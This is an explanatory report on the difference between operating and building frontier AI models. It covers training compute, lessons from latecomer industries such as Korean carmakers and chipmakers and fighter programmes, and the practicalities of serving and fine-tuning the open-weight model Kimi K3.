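# Operating and Building Frontier AI: What Separates the Two Capacities

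## What it means to operate a frontier model and to build one

An organisation can run, adapt and maintain a powerful AI model that somebody else trained, or it can train one itself. Many firms, agencies and research groups do the first, but few train their own. Fewer still keep producing models that rank with the best in the world, a moving level that people in the field call the frontier.

Outsiders easily mistake the ability to operate a frontier model for the ability to build one. A ministry that buys a data centre and downloads a model can look like an AI power, and a company that has never trained a model from scratch can truthfully announce "its own" model. To judge what such actors can do, a reader needs a few technical terms and a clear sense of which tasks are harder than others.

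### Weights, tokens and training

Today's general-purpose models are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, call the strengths of these connections weights. Training adjusts the weights. "Parameters" means much the same thing and is the usual word when counting them. *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the model, unveiled in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, meaning roughly 2.8 trillion learned numbers. In practice, a model is a very large file of these numbers plus a little code that does arithmetic with them. Anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model, but the file doesn't record how its makers arrived at the numbers.

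Language models handle text in tokens, short pieces that may be a common word or part of a rare one. Developers measure training data in tokens, and providers charge by the token.

Many of the largest models are mixtures of experts, networks with many parallel blocks called experts. For each token, a small routing component picks only a few of them. Such a model therefore has two sizes. Its total parameters are all the weights in the file, and its active parameters are those used to process a given token. DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese developer DeepSeek released in January 2025, has 671 billion total parameters. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI development, lists 37 billion of them as active. The total determines how much memory a machine needs, because any expert may be used for the next token, while the active number determines how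 much arithmetic each token requires.

Training has two broad stages. In pretraining, a developer starts with random weights and has the model predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text, while an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the model's errors. According to Bengio and colleagues, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model has learned a great deal but makes a poor assistant. Post-training then shapes its behaviour and skills. It includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of chosen examples, and reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers and penalises bad ones, as judged by automatic checks or people. Post-training uses less computing than pretraining but a lot of human labour. Since the start of 2025, it has produced a growing share of the improvement in leading models.

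Inference is the use of a finished model: text goes in, the weights stay as they are, and text comes out.

A developer can keep a model's weights private or publish them for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that most models loosely called "open source" are only open-weight, because their releases omit the training data and the tools used to process it. Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases for *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) and found that none included the data recipe required by the standard definition of open-source AI. A developer that keeps its weights private can still publish them later, but it cannot undo publication, because others keep the copies they have made.

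### Five tasks

What an actor can do with frontier AI falls into five tasks, each harder than the one before:

1. using a model through its provider's service;
2. running a model's weights oneself;
3. fine-tuning those weights for a purpose of one's own;
4. training a capable general model from scratch, that is, from random starting weights;
5. staying at the frontier, which means training new models fast enough to remain among the best.

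Using a model requires little of the customer. The customer's software sends text to the provider's application programming interface (API), a channel through which one program calls another, and pays by the token for the reply. The weights never leave the provider. *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (Gillin, 2026) reports that this was the standard arrangement for businesses during the first three years of the generative AI boom, and that in late November 2026 they were still using the leading closed models but becoming choosier about which jobs to send them. Three providers account for about 88% of US enterprises' production API use, according to *Open-weight AI* (World Economic Forum, 2026), an article by an employee of the AI company Reflection.

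Harvey, a San Francisco company that makes AI tools for law firms, is one such customer and shows how exposed they can be. *AI model costs are pushing startups towards cheaper open weights* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Harvey's gross margin fell from about 50% at the start of the year to minus 50% by June, as demand from its users increased its bill for rented models. A provider can also refuse requests, monitor for abuse or switch a model off, as happened to every user of Anthropic's two most advanced models in June 2026.

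Running the weights oneself removes that dependence but requires the ability to run them in a data centre. Hetzner, a German hosting company, does this as a business. Its *Open Weight AI Models*, online at the start of December 2026, offers models that other firms trained, served from machines in Europe. Hetzner's customers are still only using a model through a service, even though the model is open, because Hetzner holds the weights and the chips.

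Serving a very large model to many people is hard even for its maker. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. One attraction of publishing the weights was that other companies could then host the model on their own hardware. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) estimates that it would cost a state tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars to run capable models for government and critical infrastructure under its own control.

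Fine-tuning adds a training job, though a small one compared with pretraining. In August 2026, for example, Harvey released Harvey Tenet, which it made by post-training Kimi K3 on legal material. Harvey says the work took about 150 of Nvidia's B300 chips for two months, as reported in 观察者网's *又一家！美国法律AI公司放弃美国模型，转用Kimi K3* (2026). That is less than a hundredth of the hardware in a leading pretraining run, which uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Tenet outperformed Kimi K3 and the American frontier systems Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on a range of long legal tasks. Harvey's margins turned positive again after the launch and other changes in how it used AI. It still rented some models, however. Constantin describes a slide in which Anthropic reminded investors that Harvey still needed Claude Opus, one of Anthropic's models, for its hardest work. Anthropic has an obvious interest in making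 that point, but it is consistent with Tenet's results, because a fine-tuned model can outperform the leading models in one field and trail them elsewhere.

**Operating capacity** is the ability to use, run and fine-tune a model that someone else trained. Harvey could not have made Tenet if Moonshot had kept the weights of Kimi K3 private. News reports describe Tenet as Harvey's first in-house model, which is true in a commercial sense, but two months on 150 chips did not give Harvey the ability to build the successor to Kimi K3.

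**Building capacity** is the ability to train a capable general model from scratch more than once, because a single success may rest on a borrowed team or a one-off grant of computing time. Z.AI, a Beijing company that grew out of Tsinghua University and was formerly called Zhipu AI, has this capacity. It has released a series of its own large models over several years, and in November 2026 it and Concordia AI, a safety organisation, published the framework by Tse and colleagues. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. A builder also needs data and specialists, while a fine-tuner starts with weights already trained using someone else's.

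Staying at the frontier, as OpenAI and Anthropic do, is a separate capacity from building a model because the two costs move in opposite directions. Gillin used their ChatGPT and Claude as the examples of leading-edge models in November 2026. Reaching a fixed level of performance gets cheaper every year. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that better algorithms alone halve the necessary computing about every eight months. Chips improve as well, and a developer in 2026 could spend under ten million dollars to match a 2023 model that originally cost tens of millions to train. Meanwhile, the cost of the leading models' final training runs has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. A determined state can therefore "always build last year's model", as Woodward and Rogoyski put it, and still fall short of this year's.

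Z.AI has the capacity to build models, but it follows the leading developers. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as Z.AI and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, combined, according to Epoch AI, whose analyst doubts that clever engineering or copying can fully make up a tenfold shortfall. Yet Mozilla puts the resulting lag between closed and open models at only a little over four months. On the performance index Mozilla used, the four best models on 1 September 2026 were closed and the next four were open. A developer in Z.AI's position may remain a follower for years without catching up or dropping out.

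### How much computing a training run takes

The usual yardstick for the size of a training run is its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that went into it. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one addition or multiplication of two numbers. For the kind of network behind nearly all language models, a short formula gives a good estimate:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of active parameters, and D is the number of tokens the model processes in training, including repeats.

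The 6 comes from counting operations. To process a token, the network multiplies each active weight by an incoming value and adds the result to a running sum, which is two operations per weight. Learning also requires a backward pass, which computes how each weight contributed to the error and takes about four more operations per weight. EleutherAI's *Transformer Math* writes the two parts as 2ND and 4ND. The formula fits a worked example from the European Commission's guidelines, reproduced in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, in which 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens give 6 × (3.8 × 10⁹) × (3.3 × 10¹²), or about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP.

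Epoch AI's *Estimation* specifies that N must be the number of active parameters for a mixture-of-experts model. Using DeepSeek-R1's total parameter count instead would overstate its training compute about eighteenfold.

The formula is useful because outsiders can often learn N and D when a developer discloses little else. But it leaves out much of the computing needed to build a model. Applied to pretraining, it omits post-training, where reinforcement learning in particular can use a lot of computing because the model has to generate many attempts before there is anything to reward. It also omits the many experiments, some of them failures, that developers run to find out which designs and data mixtures work. Epoch AI finds that most of the computing AI companies pay for goes to experiments, at followers such as MiniMax and Z.AI as well as at the leaders. An estimate of C for a published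 model therefore covers the smaller part of what its developer spends on computing.

C also does not translate directly into a number of chips. Memory limits and network delays keep large training runs at roughly 30–50% of their hardware's theoretical speed, according to Epoch AI, so a builder needs two or three times the capacity calculated from theoretical speed. Less experienced teams may well do worse.

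The formula also doesn't account for the quality of the data or the training method. A trillion tokens of carefully filtered text count the same as a trillion tokens of junk, and a 2026 training method counts the same as a 2023 one. If the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months, it falls more than twentyfold in three years, and the same C then corresponds to a far more capable model.

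A large training compute figure for a company's model does not show that the company can build a frontier model, because the figure may include compute used by another organisation. Epoch AI counts the pretraining of a base model towards the total for any model that incorporates it, and records fine-tuning in a separate column. By that convention, Harvey Tenet's total would include all of Kimi K3's training compute, nearly all of which Moonshot paid for.

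### Why the distinction matters

The difference between operating and building a model affects who could acquire dangerous capabilities, such as serious help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. If only closed models have such a capability, an outsider must get past the provider's safeguards, steal the weights or build an equivalent model. Once an open-weight model has it, the capacity to operate that model is enough. Fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards, and Tse and colleagues note that a single modified copy can then circulate to people who could never have made it. They add that misuse at the frontier is for now mainly a matter of well-resourced actors, because the largest models take substantial computing and expertise to serve and fine-tune.

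The difference between building and leading also matters here. If a model becomes dangerous at some fixed level of skill, a follower four months behind the frontier will reach that level four months after the leader. If the danger instead comes from an attacker having a better model than the defender, the risk depends on the lag itself.

The other question is whom rules should address. The provider of a closed model can monitor its users and cut them off, so a rule that binds the provider reaches everyone downstream. A builder that publishes weights loses that control on release. Tse and colleagues observe that even a safety fix then works only if the people running the model choose to adopt it, and a regulator has to deal with hosts like Hetzner and fine-tuners like Harvey, which far outnumber builders and may be in any country. A rule for builders alone would miss Harvey, while a rule for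 anyone who modifies a powerful model would cover both Harvey and a graduate student adapting the same weights for a thesis.

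## What latecomer industries learned about running plants and designing them

For much of the twentieth century, governments and firms outside the rich industrial countries bought whole factories from abroad. The supplier shipped the machinery, installed it, taught local staff to run it and left. Many of these plants ran well, but few of their owners later designed better ones. Economists call such firms and countries latecomers, because they enter an industry after others have established its technology. Researchers have written extensively about why some latecomers learn to change the technology they buy and most do not.

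Research on latecomer industries covers steel, cars, chips and aircraft. Applying it to AI is an inference, and the comparison fails in some important ways. But the research draws on decades of cases, and the gap it describes between running plants and designing them looks a lot like the gap between operating a model and building one.

### Running a plant and changing it

The distinction between production capacity and technological capability goes back to *Accumulating technological capability in developing countries* (Bell and Pavitt, 1993), a paper that two University of Sussex economists presented at a World Bank conference in 1992. As Cimoli and della Giusta (1998) restate it in *The Nature of Technological Change and Its Main Implications*, production capacity consists of the equipment, the labour skills, the specifications of products and inputs, and the organisation that holds them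 together. Technological capability consists of the knowledge, experience and institutions that a firm or country needs to generate and manage technical change. For example, a steel mill can hit its rated output every month for twenty years even if nobody on the site knows how to redesign the furnace for a different ore.

Bell and Pavitt argued that production capacity does not turn into technological capability with time. It often had in early factories, because the people who ran the machines also repaired and rebuilt them, and some went on to become machine makers. As plants grew larger and more complex, firms moved that work into design offices, engineering departments and laboratories. An operator now learns to run the plant within limits its designers chose and never sees the options they rejected. Experience makes the operator quicker and steadier at the same task. A firm that wants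 to learn how to change the plant has to invest separately in engineers who experiment and in projects whose main product is know-how.

*Industrial Policies, Patterns of Learning and Development* (Cimoli, Dosi and Yu, 2020) describes technological learning as local and cumulative, meaning that firms tend to find new techniques close to the ones they already use and build on problems they have already solved. A firm that has only solved operating problems therefore gets better at running plants.

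Gehl Sampath and Oyeyinka (2008), in *Technological Capability and Development*, find that countries move easily from craft production to modern manufacturing but often stall or slip back when they try to design their own products. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *The Challenges of Technology and Economic Catch-up in Emerging Economies*, call this second step the passage from a "sweat" stage to a "design" stage. They argue that to get through it, a country has to change its institutions and incentives, not just do more of what worked before.

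Other scholars divided the ladder more finely. In 1992, Sanjaya Lall sorted a firm's skills by function and difficulty. Linsu Kim, a Korean management scholar whose 1997 book followed his country's firms from imitation to innovation, used three categories. Fagerberg and Srholec's *The Role of “Capabilities” in Development* lists them as production, investment and innovation capability. Production capability covers running and maintaining a plant. Investment capability covers choosing, preparing, setting up and commissioning a new one. Innovation capability covers creating new products and processes.

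Outsiders tend to overlook investment capability. A firm with this capability can build a second plant of a known type without the supplier's engineers, even though it could not have invented the process. By inference, the nearest equivalent in AI is a team that assembles its own cluster of chips and pretrains a respectable model using methods others have published. A team that can do this repeatedly has building capacity, but it may still lack the innovation capability needed to be at the frontier.

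Knowledge that is free to read can still be hard to use, and the concept of absorptive capacity explains why. Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal, two American management scholars, gave that name in 1990 to a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, take it in and put it to commercial use. According to Fagerberg and Srholec's summary, they thought this ability depended mostly on what the firm already knew, which reflected its past research. A company that does no research can therefore get much less out of a paper than a rival that does. Cohen and Levinthal also warned that specialists may fail to take in new knowledge from outside their field. *Technological Effort in Industrial Development* (Dahlman and Westphal, 1982) had made a related point about countries, arguing that a country's own technological effort remains important even when it imports technology.

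### Korean cars and memory chips

Hyundai Motor, founded by the Hyundai group in 1967, began as an operator, assembling Ford Cortinas from 1968. For its own first model, the Pony of 1975, it bought the styling from Italdesign in Turin and the engine and transmission technology from Mitsubishi. It also hired George Turnbull, a former British Leyland executive, who brought several British engineers with him. A package deal with one foreign partner would have been easier, but Hyundai learned a good deal by having to fit the pieces together itself.

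The Pony still depended on Mitsubishi's engine. In 1984 Hyundai opened a separate research centre to develop its own engine, recruited Korean engineers with American doctorates and industry experience, and paid Ricardo, a British engine consultancy, to help with the design. Kim's history of the project describes prototype after prototype breaking in testing, and more than 300 test engines in all. The finished engine, the Alpha, went on sale in 1991, some 23 years after the first Korean-built Cortina. In the following decade Hyundai licensed one of its engine designs to Mitsubishi.

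Samsung moved faster in memory chips, partly because it had been making simple chips for watches and household electronics since the mid-1970s. Its founder committed the group to memory in February 1983. Samsung licensed the design of a 64-kilobit chip from Micron, then a small American maker, and had working chips before the end of the year, more than three years after American firms. It also opened a laboratory in California and staffed it with Korean-born engineers from American chip companies. For the next generation, the California team and a team in Korea worked on the same chip in parallel. Samsung lost heavily when memory prices collapsed in the mid-1980s but kept building. By 1992 it was among the first companies with a working 64-megabit chip, and by 1993 it was the world's largest maker of memory chips.

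Samsung's failure in the car industry suggests that money and determination are not enough. The group entered the industry in the 1990s with technology from Nissan, sold its first cars in 1998, during the Asian financial crisis, and put the business into receivership the next year.

Korean patents provide some evidence beyond individual companies. Korea grants utility models, a lesser kind of patent, for small improvements to devices, including imported ones. *From catch-up to frontier* (Jee and Hötte, 2025) used citations to identify which US patents held by Korean applicants built on these utility models, directly or through other patents. Those that did had more influence worldwide, as measured by how often later patents cited them. They also contributed more to value added in Korea relative to value added abroad. The correlation does not prove that early tinkering caused the later success,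 since able firms may do more of everything, but it does count against the view that imitation cannot lead to innovation. The evidence covers only inventors who altered what they copied, at least a little, because a firm that runs an imported machine exactly as delivered has no improvement to register.

### Latin American cars and machinery

Brazil started well ahead of Korea. From 1956 its government offered foreign carmakers a protected market if they built cars locally with almost entirely Brazilian parts, and Argentina and Mexico soon adopted similar schemes. The policy succeeded in attracting factories, and in 1980 Brazil produced more than a million vehicles while Korea produced fewer than 130,000. But the factories belonged mainly to companies such as Volkswagen, General Motors, Ford and Fiat, which kept most of their design work in their home countries, and import barriers shielded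 the Brazilian plants from competition with the best foreign cars. By 1990 Korea was making more vehicles than Brazil, and Hyundai was finishing the Alpha engine.

The Latin American plants also learned, but they learned different things. Figueiredo's *Government policy, firm-level capabilities, and knowledge linkages* quotes an observation by Lall that explains much of the difference. Firms in inward-looking economies learn to make do with local materials, stretch their equipment and shrink plants to fit a small market, while exporters learn to cut costs, raise quality and bring out new products. Brazil's ethanol-fuelled car, which Fiat put on sale in 1979, came from the inward-looking kind of learning. It took real engineering, but it addressed a problem that few foreign buyers had.

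Machinery shows a similar pattern. According to a United Nations University comparison, Brazil had advanced technology in many areas of heavy industry, but also large areas that could not compete internationally. Mexico was similar but less able to make its own capital goods, the machines that other factories use. India's industrial sector was very diverse, but much of it was inefficient and obsolete. The four East Asian economies in the comparison were the most dynamic and competitive. Lall's *The Technological Structure and Performance of Developing Country Manufactured Exports, 1985-1998* puts East Asia's share of the developing world's manufactured exports at 70 percent.

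Governments intervened heavily in both regions, so intervention alone cannot explain the difference. Cimoli and della Giusta point to the conditions attached to state support. South Korea and Taiwan tied state credit tightly to export performance, so firms had to show what they had learned by selling to foreign customers, whom their governments could not control. The Latin American economies mostly produced for their home markets. Foreign ownership and the debt crisis of the 1980s also set the regions apart, and the comparison can't fully separate their effects from those of the export conditions.

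Opening the market later did not automatically repair the damage. Figueiredo studied how 46 firms making electronics, motorcycles, bicycles and parts in Manaus, in northern Brazil, responded when the country liberalised trade in the 1990s. Some built up the ability to innovate, which Figueiredo attributes to a combination of government policy, foreign competition, local supporting organisations and the firms' own efforts, rather than to trade openness alone.

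### Jet engines and stealth fighters

Korea's successes were in commercial products that a determined firm could buy, take apart and improve. Combat aircraft are harder to copy. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, Gilli and Gilli (2019) argue that copying the best weapons has become much harder over the past century, even for countries with money, industry and good spies.

The article starts from two conditions that an imitator needs. The skills and facilities for using foreign know-how must be fairly easy to acquire, and the know-how must be transferable. Both conditions held in the early twentieth century. In 1905 the Japanese navy sailed mostly British-made warships, and by 1912–13 Japan had commissioned two battleships that beat their British counterparts in speed and tonnage. Imperial Germany, one of the article's two main cases, quickly matched Britain's big-gun battleship *Dreadnought*.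 The main obstacles then were capital and large-scale production, and ordinary factories could help. Rolls-Royce, a carmaker, was delivering good aircraft engines within a year of starting to make them.

Complexity then undermined both conditions. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4 fighter of 1958 had 1,000 lines of software, and the F-35 of 2015 had 5.6 million. Tolerances also shrank. Three screw heads protruding an eighth of an inch can spoil a stealth aircraft's low visibility to radar. Gilli and Gilli conclude that much of what engineers know about such machines is now tacit, meaning they gained it through experience and cannot fully write it down. An engineer with thirty years in manufacturing may see at once that one design will be easier to make than another but be unable to explain why.

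Stolen documents are worth less than they appear. The Soviet Union learned how American engineers made quiet submarine propellers, with help from the John Walker spy ring, but its milling machines were not accurate enough to cut such propellers. It later bought suitable machines from a Japanese supplier in breach of Western export controls. Japan's F-2 fighter shows that wealth and access to an ally's technology are not enough either. After decades of joint work with the United States, Japan built an aircraft that was no better than the American F-16C it was based on and cost at least twice as much.

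The article's other main case, covering 1991 to 2018, is China's attempt to match the American F-22 stealth fighter. When the J-20 stealth fighter first appeared, Cheung (2011) found that the Chinese engine industry had not yet started serial production of its own high-performance turbofans, although it claimed to have mastered their development some years before. China was importing Russian engines instead. In 2014, testimony in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Factors influencing the advancement of China's military technology* drew a distinction close to Bell and Pavitt's. According to the testimony, manufacturing was no longer an obstacle to Chinese weapons production, but applied research and development, outside a few areas such as missiles, was not yet good enough for modern weapons.

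The evidence suggests that learning to design is slow and expensive for latecomers, but not impossible. Warrior Maven's *China's Air Force Is Powerful, But There Is One Giant Problem* reports that newer J-20 prototypes fly with upgraded Chinese WS-10 engines, but that little public information exists about the engines' quality. MITRE's *Arming the Eagle, Outpacing the Dragon* (2022) describes considerable progress over two decades in modernizing the Chinese military. China kept spending and trying, as Hyundai did with its 300 test engines, but on a much larger scale.

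Smaller programmes did worse. Sirrs's *Chasing the Chimera of the Indigenous Jet Fighter* examines attempts by Argentina, Egypt and India to build their own jet fighters after the Second World War. They hired some of the world's best designers. Kurt Tank, who had designed Germany's Fw 190, worked in Argentina and then in India, and Willy Messerschmitt designed a fighter for Egypt. Their aircraft flew, but Argentina and Egypt never put theirs into regular production, and India's entered service with engines too weak to reach the speed its designers had intended.

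### What the successful firms paid for, and what it would mean for AI

Hyundai and Samsung both spent money on learning before it could earn them anything. They took apart and copied foreign products, then modified them. They hired people who had done the work elsewhere and paired them with local teams who stayed on, which the postwar fighter programmes failed to do well. They sold abroad, and they started each project soon enough after the last that the same engineers could apply what they had learned. Researchers picked many of these cases because they succeeded, so the cases don't show that these practices are enough for success. Still, the firms that stalled usually lacked several of them.

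If the pattern carries over to AI, and no study cited here shows that it does, one would expect the following:

1. Organisations that serve and fine-tune other developers' models for years will not become builders by doing so. Those that do become builders will have set up a pretraining team with its own budget.
2. A new builder's first model will usually be mediocre. Whether it trains a second and a third will say more about its prospects than the launch of the first.
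3. Recruits from leading developers, like published methods and stolen documents, will help a team that already trains models far more than one that does not.
4. A state-backed developer with guaranteed customers at home will tend to fall behind one that must win users abroad.
5. Many actors will settle in the middle, adapting foreign models to local languages, laws and industries. They may do this very well and still depend on somebody else for the next model.

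### Where the comparison with plants breaks down

Operating capacity in AI can spread much faster than factories ever did, because copying a model's weights takes only a download and some storage, while a second steel mill costs nearly as much as the first. The main limits are the supply of chips and of people who can run them.

Latecomers acquired investment capability by putting up plants. They argued with suppliers, laid foundations, and learned during commissioning why the drawings were wrong. Someone who downloads a model skips the equivalent experience, because another organisation trained the model months earlier. The gap between operating and building may therefore be wider in AI than it was in steel.

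Using a model does little to close the gap between operating one and building one. An engineer can dismantle a car engine, measure the parts and work out a good deal about how to make them. An open-weight release shows the network's layout, such as the number of layers and experts, but not which documents the developer discarded, in what order the model saw the rest, or which designs failed before this one worked. When the model gives a bad answer, the weights don't show which training decision led to it. Turbine blades present a similar problem, because a laboratory can analyse the alloy without learning how the foundry cast and cooled it.

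Operators learn some of the skills needed to build models. To serve a large model, engineers have to split it across many chips, manage memory and cope with hardware failures. Training requires the same skills, especially during reinforcement learning. Teams that fine-tune models learn more, because they run a real training job and see how data changes behaviour. This experience could give an operator a head start on the engineering side of building, but it helps much less with choosing the data and design for a new model.

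AI researchers have published much of their method, which is the strongest evidence against a pessimistic reading. Papers describe the network designs and training methods, and anyone can download working training code. In this respect AI seems closer to the assembly line than to the stealth fighter. Gilli and Gilli recount that the assembly line spread partly because Ford gave its methods "full and unrestricted publicity". But even open releases tend to leave out how the training data was selected and prepared, and developers have little reason to write up their failures. By Cohen and Levinthal's argument, the readers who gain most from what is published are also those who have already trained a model.

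Practice also takes little compute, at least on a small scale. By the formula C ≈ 6 × N × D, training a model with one billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes 6 × 10⁹ × (2 × 10¹⁰), or 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations. A single data-centre chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would finish in about three and a half days. The model would be weak, and some problems only appear on thousands of chips. But a university group can go through the whole training process, fail, and try again the next week, sooner than Hyundai's engine team could.

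A language model also differs from any machine that latecomers imported because it can help build its successor. A capable model can write training code, find errors in it and explain a paper to a newcomer. Industrial history has no precedent for this, so it offers little basis for judging how much faster latecomers could learn to build frontier models. A model should help most with knowledge that people have written down, and less with a leading developer's unpublished experience.

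Faults also matter less in language models than in fighter engines. In The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), the Gillis point out that even a 0.1 percent probability of engine failure is unacceptable in a single-engine fighter. A language model that makes slightly more mistakes than the best one still attracts many users, so a follower can sell imperfect work and learn from it, as Korean firms did with their early exports. Jee and Hötte add that Korea's strategy favoured technologies with short cycles, in which each generation soon replaces the last. AI's cycles are very short, which helps newcomers because a leader's older knowledge quickly loses value, but also means that any success of their own is valuable for less time.

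These differences make AI more like the battleships of 1910 than the F-22. Chips are general-purpose goods that many industries use, much of the science is public, and the largest barriers are capital and scale, as they were for Germany and Japan. A lag of only a few months, like that of the best open models, would be very surprising in jet engines. But Germany and Japan already had shipyards, steelworks and naval engineers when they began to copy. An actor that cannot get chips may instead be in the position of the Soviet propeller makers, who had the instructions but no machine that could carry them out.

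## Running and fine-tuning a model someone else trained

Kimi K3 has been free to download since 27 July 2026. At about 1.56 terabytes, the file would fit on an ordinary hard drive, but running the model requires at least eight of Nvidia's newer data-centre chips and people who know how to use them efficiently. Most of what operators learned from K3 still applies to its successor, K3.1 Pro, because the two models are the same size. According to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026), the weights Moonshot published in November again have 2.8 trillion total parameters, about 104 billion of them active.

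### Renting access or holding the weights

Using a provider's service is easy, but the provider can withdraw a model, sometimes on a government's orders. In *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment*, Kan, Wang and Patel (2026) think it is plausible that OpenAI and Anthropic will eventually stop selling API access to their most capable models.

An organisation that holds the weights avoids that risk. Its data also stays on its own machines, and the model stays the same until the organisation changes it. Grogan (2026) argues in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that open weights give a government more control than any vendor's service, because no vendor can take them back. That is true of weights the government already holds, but a model becomes outdated, and Kan and colleagues point out that a developer who publishes one model may not publish the next. They imagine an organisation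 in 2028 that is stuck with a 2027 model because its security rules forbid outside services.

Open weights also come with licences, some of which are getting stricter. The July 2025 licence for Kimi K2 was a standard permissive text, except that any product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue had to display the model's name (Willison, 2026). Moonshot AI kept that condition for K3 and added another for companies that sell "Model as a Service", meaning access that lets a customer control the inputs, parameters or training data. If such a company and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over any twelve months, it must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use. The limit applies to all their revenue, so a large cloud company exceeds it even if it has earned nothing from Kimi.

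The new condition doesn't apply to most other operators. Moonshot exempts purely internal use, and its definition of Model as a Service excludes products that build the model into specific features. Harvey's legal tools seem to be exempt for that second reason. Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* reads the clause as a way for Moonshot to collect a share of hosts' revenue, and warns that the clause adds a risk while the US government debates how to discourage the use of Chinese models.

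How a company gets access to a model can matter as much as the model's licence. Moonshot lets anyone who downloads Kimi K3 modify and build on it. But Databricks, which hosts Kimi models, forbids its customers to use the models or their outputs to build or distil a competing model. A company that plans to fine-tune a hosted model should therefore read the host's terms as well as the developer's.

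### Fitting the model into memory

A chip can only work quickly with weights held in its own fast memory, so sizing starts with the size of the file. Moonshot stores most of K3's weights at 4 bits each, or half a byte:

2.8 × 10¹² weights × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 × 10¹² bytes, or 1.4 terabytes

The model does not fit on eight chips with 180 gigabytes each, such as Nvidia's B200. Together they hold 1,440 gigabytes, and Hyperstack, a company that rents out chips, measured the download at 1,560.94 gigabytes. At 4 bits per weight, the model would take up only 1,400 gigabytes, but the 4-bit format also stores a scaling factor for each small block of weights, and Moonshot keeps some parts of the model at higher precision.

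SGLang's *Kimi K3*, the instructions for one of the two main open-source programs for serving such models, lists the number of machines needed for each kind of chip. The totals come out surprisingly close:

| Nvidia chip | Memory per chip | Chips needed | Total memory | Left after loading K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 GB | 32 | 2,560 GB | about 1,000 GB |
| H200 | 141 GB | 16 | 2,256 GB | about 700 GB |
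| B200 | 180 GB | 16 | 2,880 GB | about 1,320 GB |
| B300 | 288 GB | 8 | 2,304 GB | about 740 GB |

Huawei's Ascend 950 is also on SGLang's list, at 32 cards, so an operator without access to Nvidia's chips has an alternative.

Speed depends on how the chips are connected as well as on their total memory, because chips in separate machines exchange data over a network that is slower than the links inside one machine. Umans' *Kimi K3 from day zero* describes how a self-funded provider got the model running from the public download and compared several arrangements. With sixteen requests at once, a single B300 machine produced 552 tokens a second, while a pair of B200 machines produced 368. Each B300 chip therefore produced three times as many tokens as each B200 chip, and it rents for about 1.4 times as much.

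Hyperstack offered 32 H100s for $64 an hour after K3's release, or $2 per chip-hour. That is about $560,000 a year, or $1,536 a day. The daily cost would buy about 102 million output tokens from Umans at its price of $15 per million. To produce that many in a day, the renter would have to average nearly 1,200 tokens a second, slightly more than the best rate Umans measured on two B300 machines. This comparison leaves out input tokens, which services also charge for, so an operator with very long prompts would break even sooner. Still, an organisation with modest or irregular demand will rarely save money by running K3 itself and needs some other reason to do so, such as confidentiality or independence.

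### Serving many people at once

A language model writes one token at a time. For each token, the chips must fetch the active weights from memory, which usually takes longer than the arithmetic. Operators therefore use batching, in which the chips fetch the weights once and use them to compute the next token for many users.

A user who ran K3 on sixteen H200s posted measurements on Moonshot AI's page on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. A single request got 16.8 tokens a second. With 54 requests at once, total output rose almost ninefold, to 147 tokens a second, while the typical wait for a 512-token answer roughly doubled, from 28 seconds to 60. At $2 per chip-hour, a million output tokens would cost about $530 with one user and $60 with 54. Both figures are far above the $15 that Umans charges, even though H200s normally rent for more than H100s. Part of the reason is that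 H200s lack hardware for 4-bit arithmetic, and throughput was still rising when the test stopped.

Memory limits how far an operator can take batching. While a model writes, it keeps intermediate results for every earlier token in the conversation so that it doesn't have to recompute them. Engineers call this store the KV cache, after the "keys" and "values" it holds. For an ordinary network:

bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

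Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from 2024, has 80 layers with 8 key-value heads each. For every token, each head stores a key and a value, each made up of 128 numbers at 2 bytes per number. This cache takes up 327,680 bytes per token, or about 33 gigabytes for a conversation of 100,000 tokens. Coding agents easily reach that length because they read whole files and run for hours.

Moonshot designed K3 to need much less memory for its cache. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) explains that 69 of its layers keep a running state of fixed size, and only 24 hold a cache that grows with the conversation. On the sixteen H200s, this cache took less than a tenth as much memory per token as Llama's. But the weights filled about 103 of each chip's 141 gigabytes, and the cache had room for 308,608 tokens in total, enough for three conversations of 100,000 tokens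 each.

The service can stall when the cache fills up. Umans first set up two B200 machines in a way that could safely run only two long agent sessions at once. At four and eight sessions, the cache reached 95–98% full and work stopped. Umans then split the model across the same sixteen chips differently, which gave roughly ten times the capacity but made each session slower. The change required no new hardware, but it did require engineers who knew the options and had time to try them.

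Operators can also save a conversation's cache and reuse it when the user replies. Umans sent K3 a prompt of just over a million tokens and waited 151 seconds for the first word. The follow-up, which repeated nearly all of that text, took 2 seconds.

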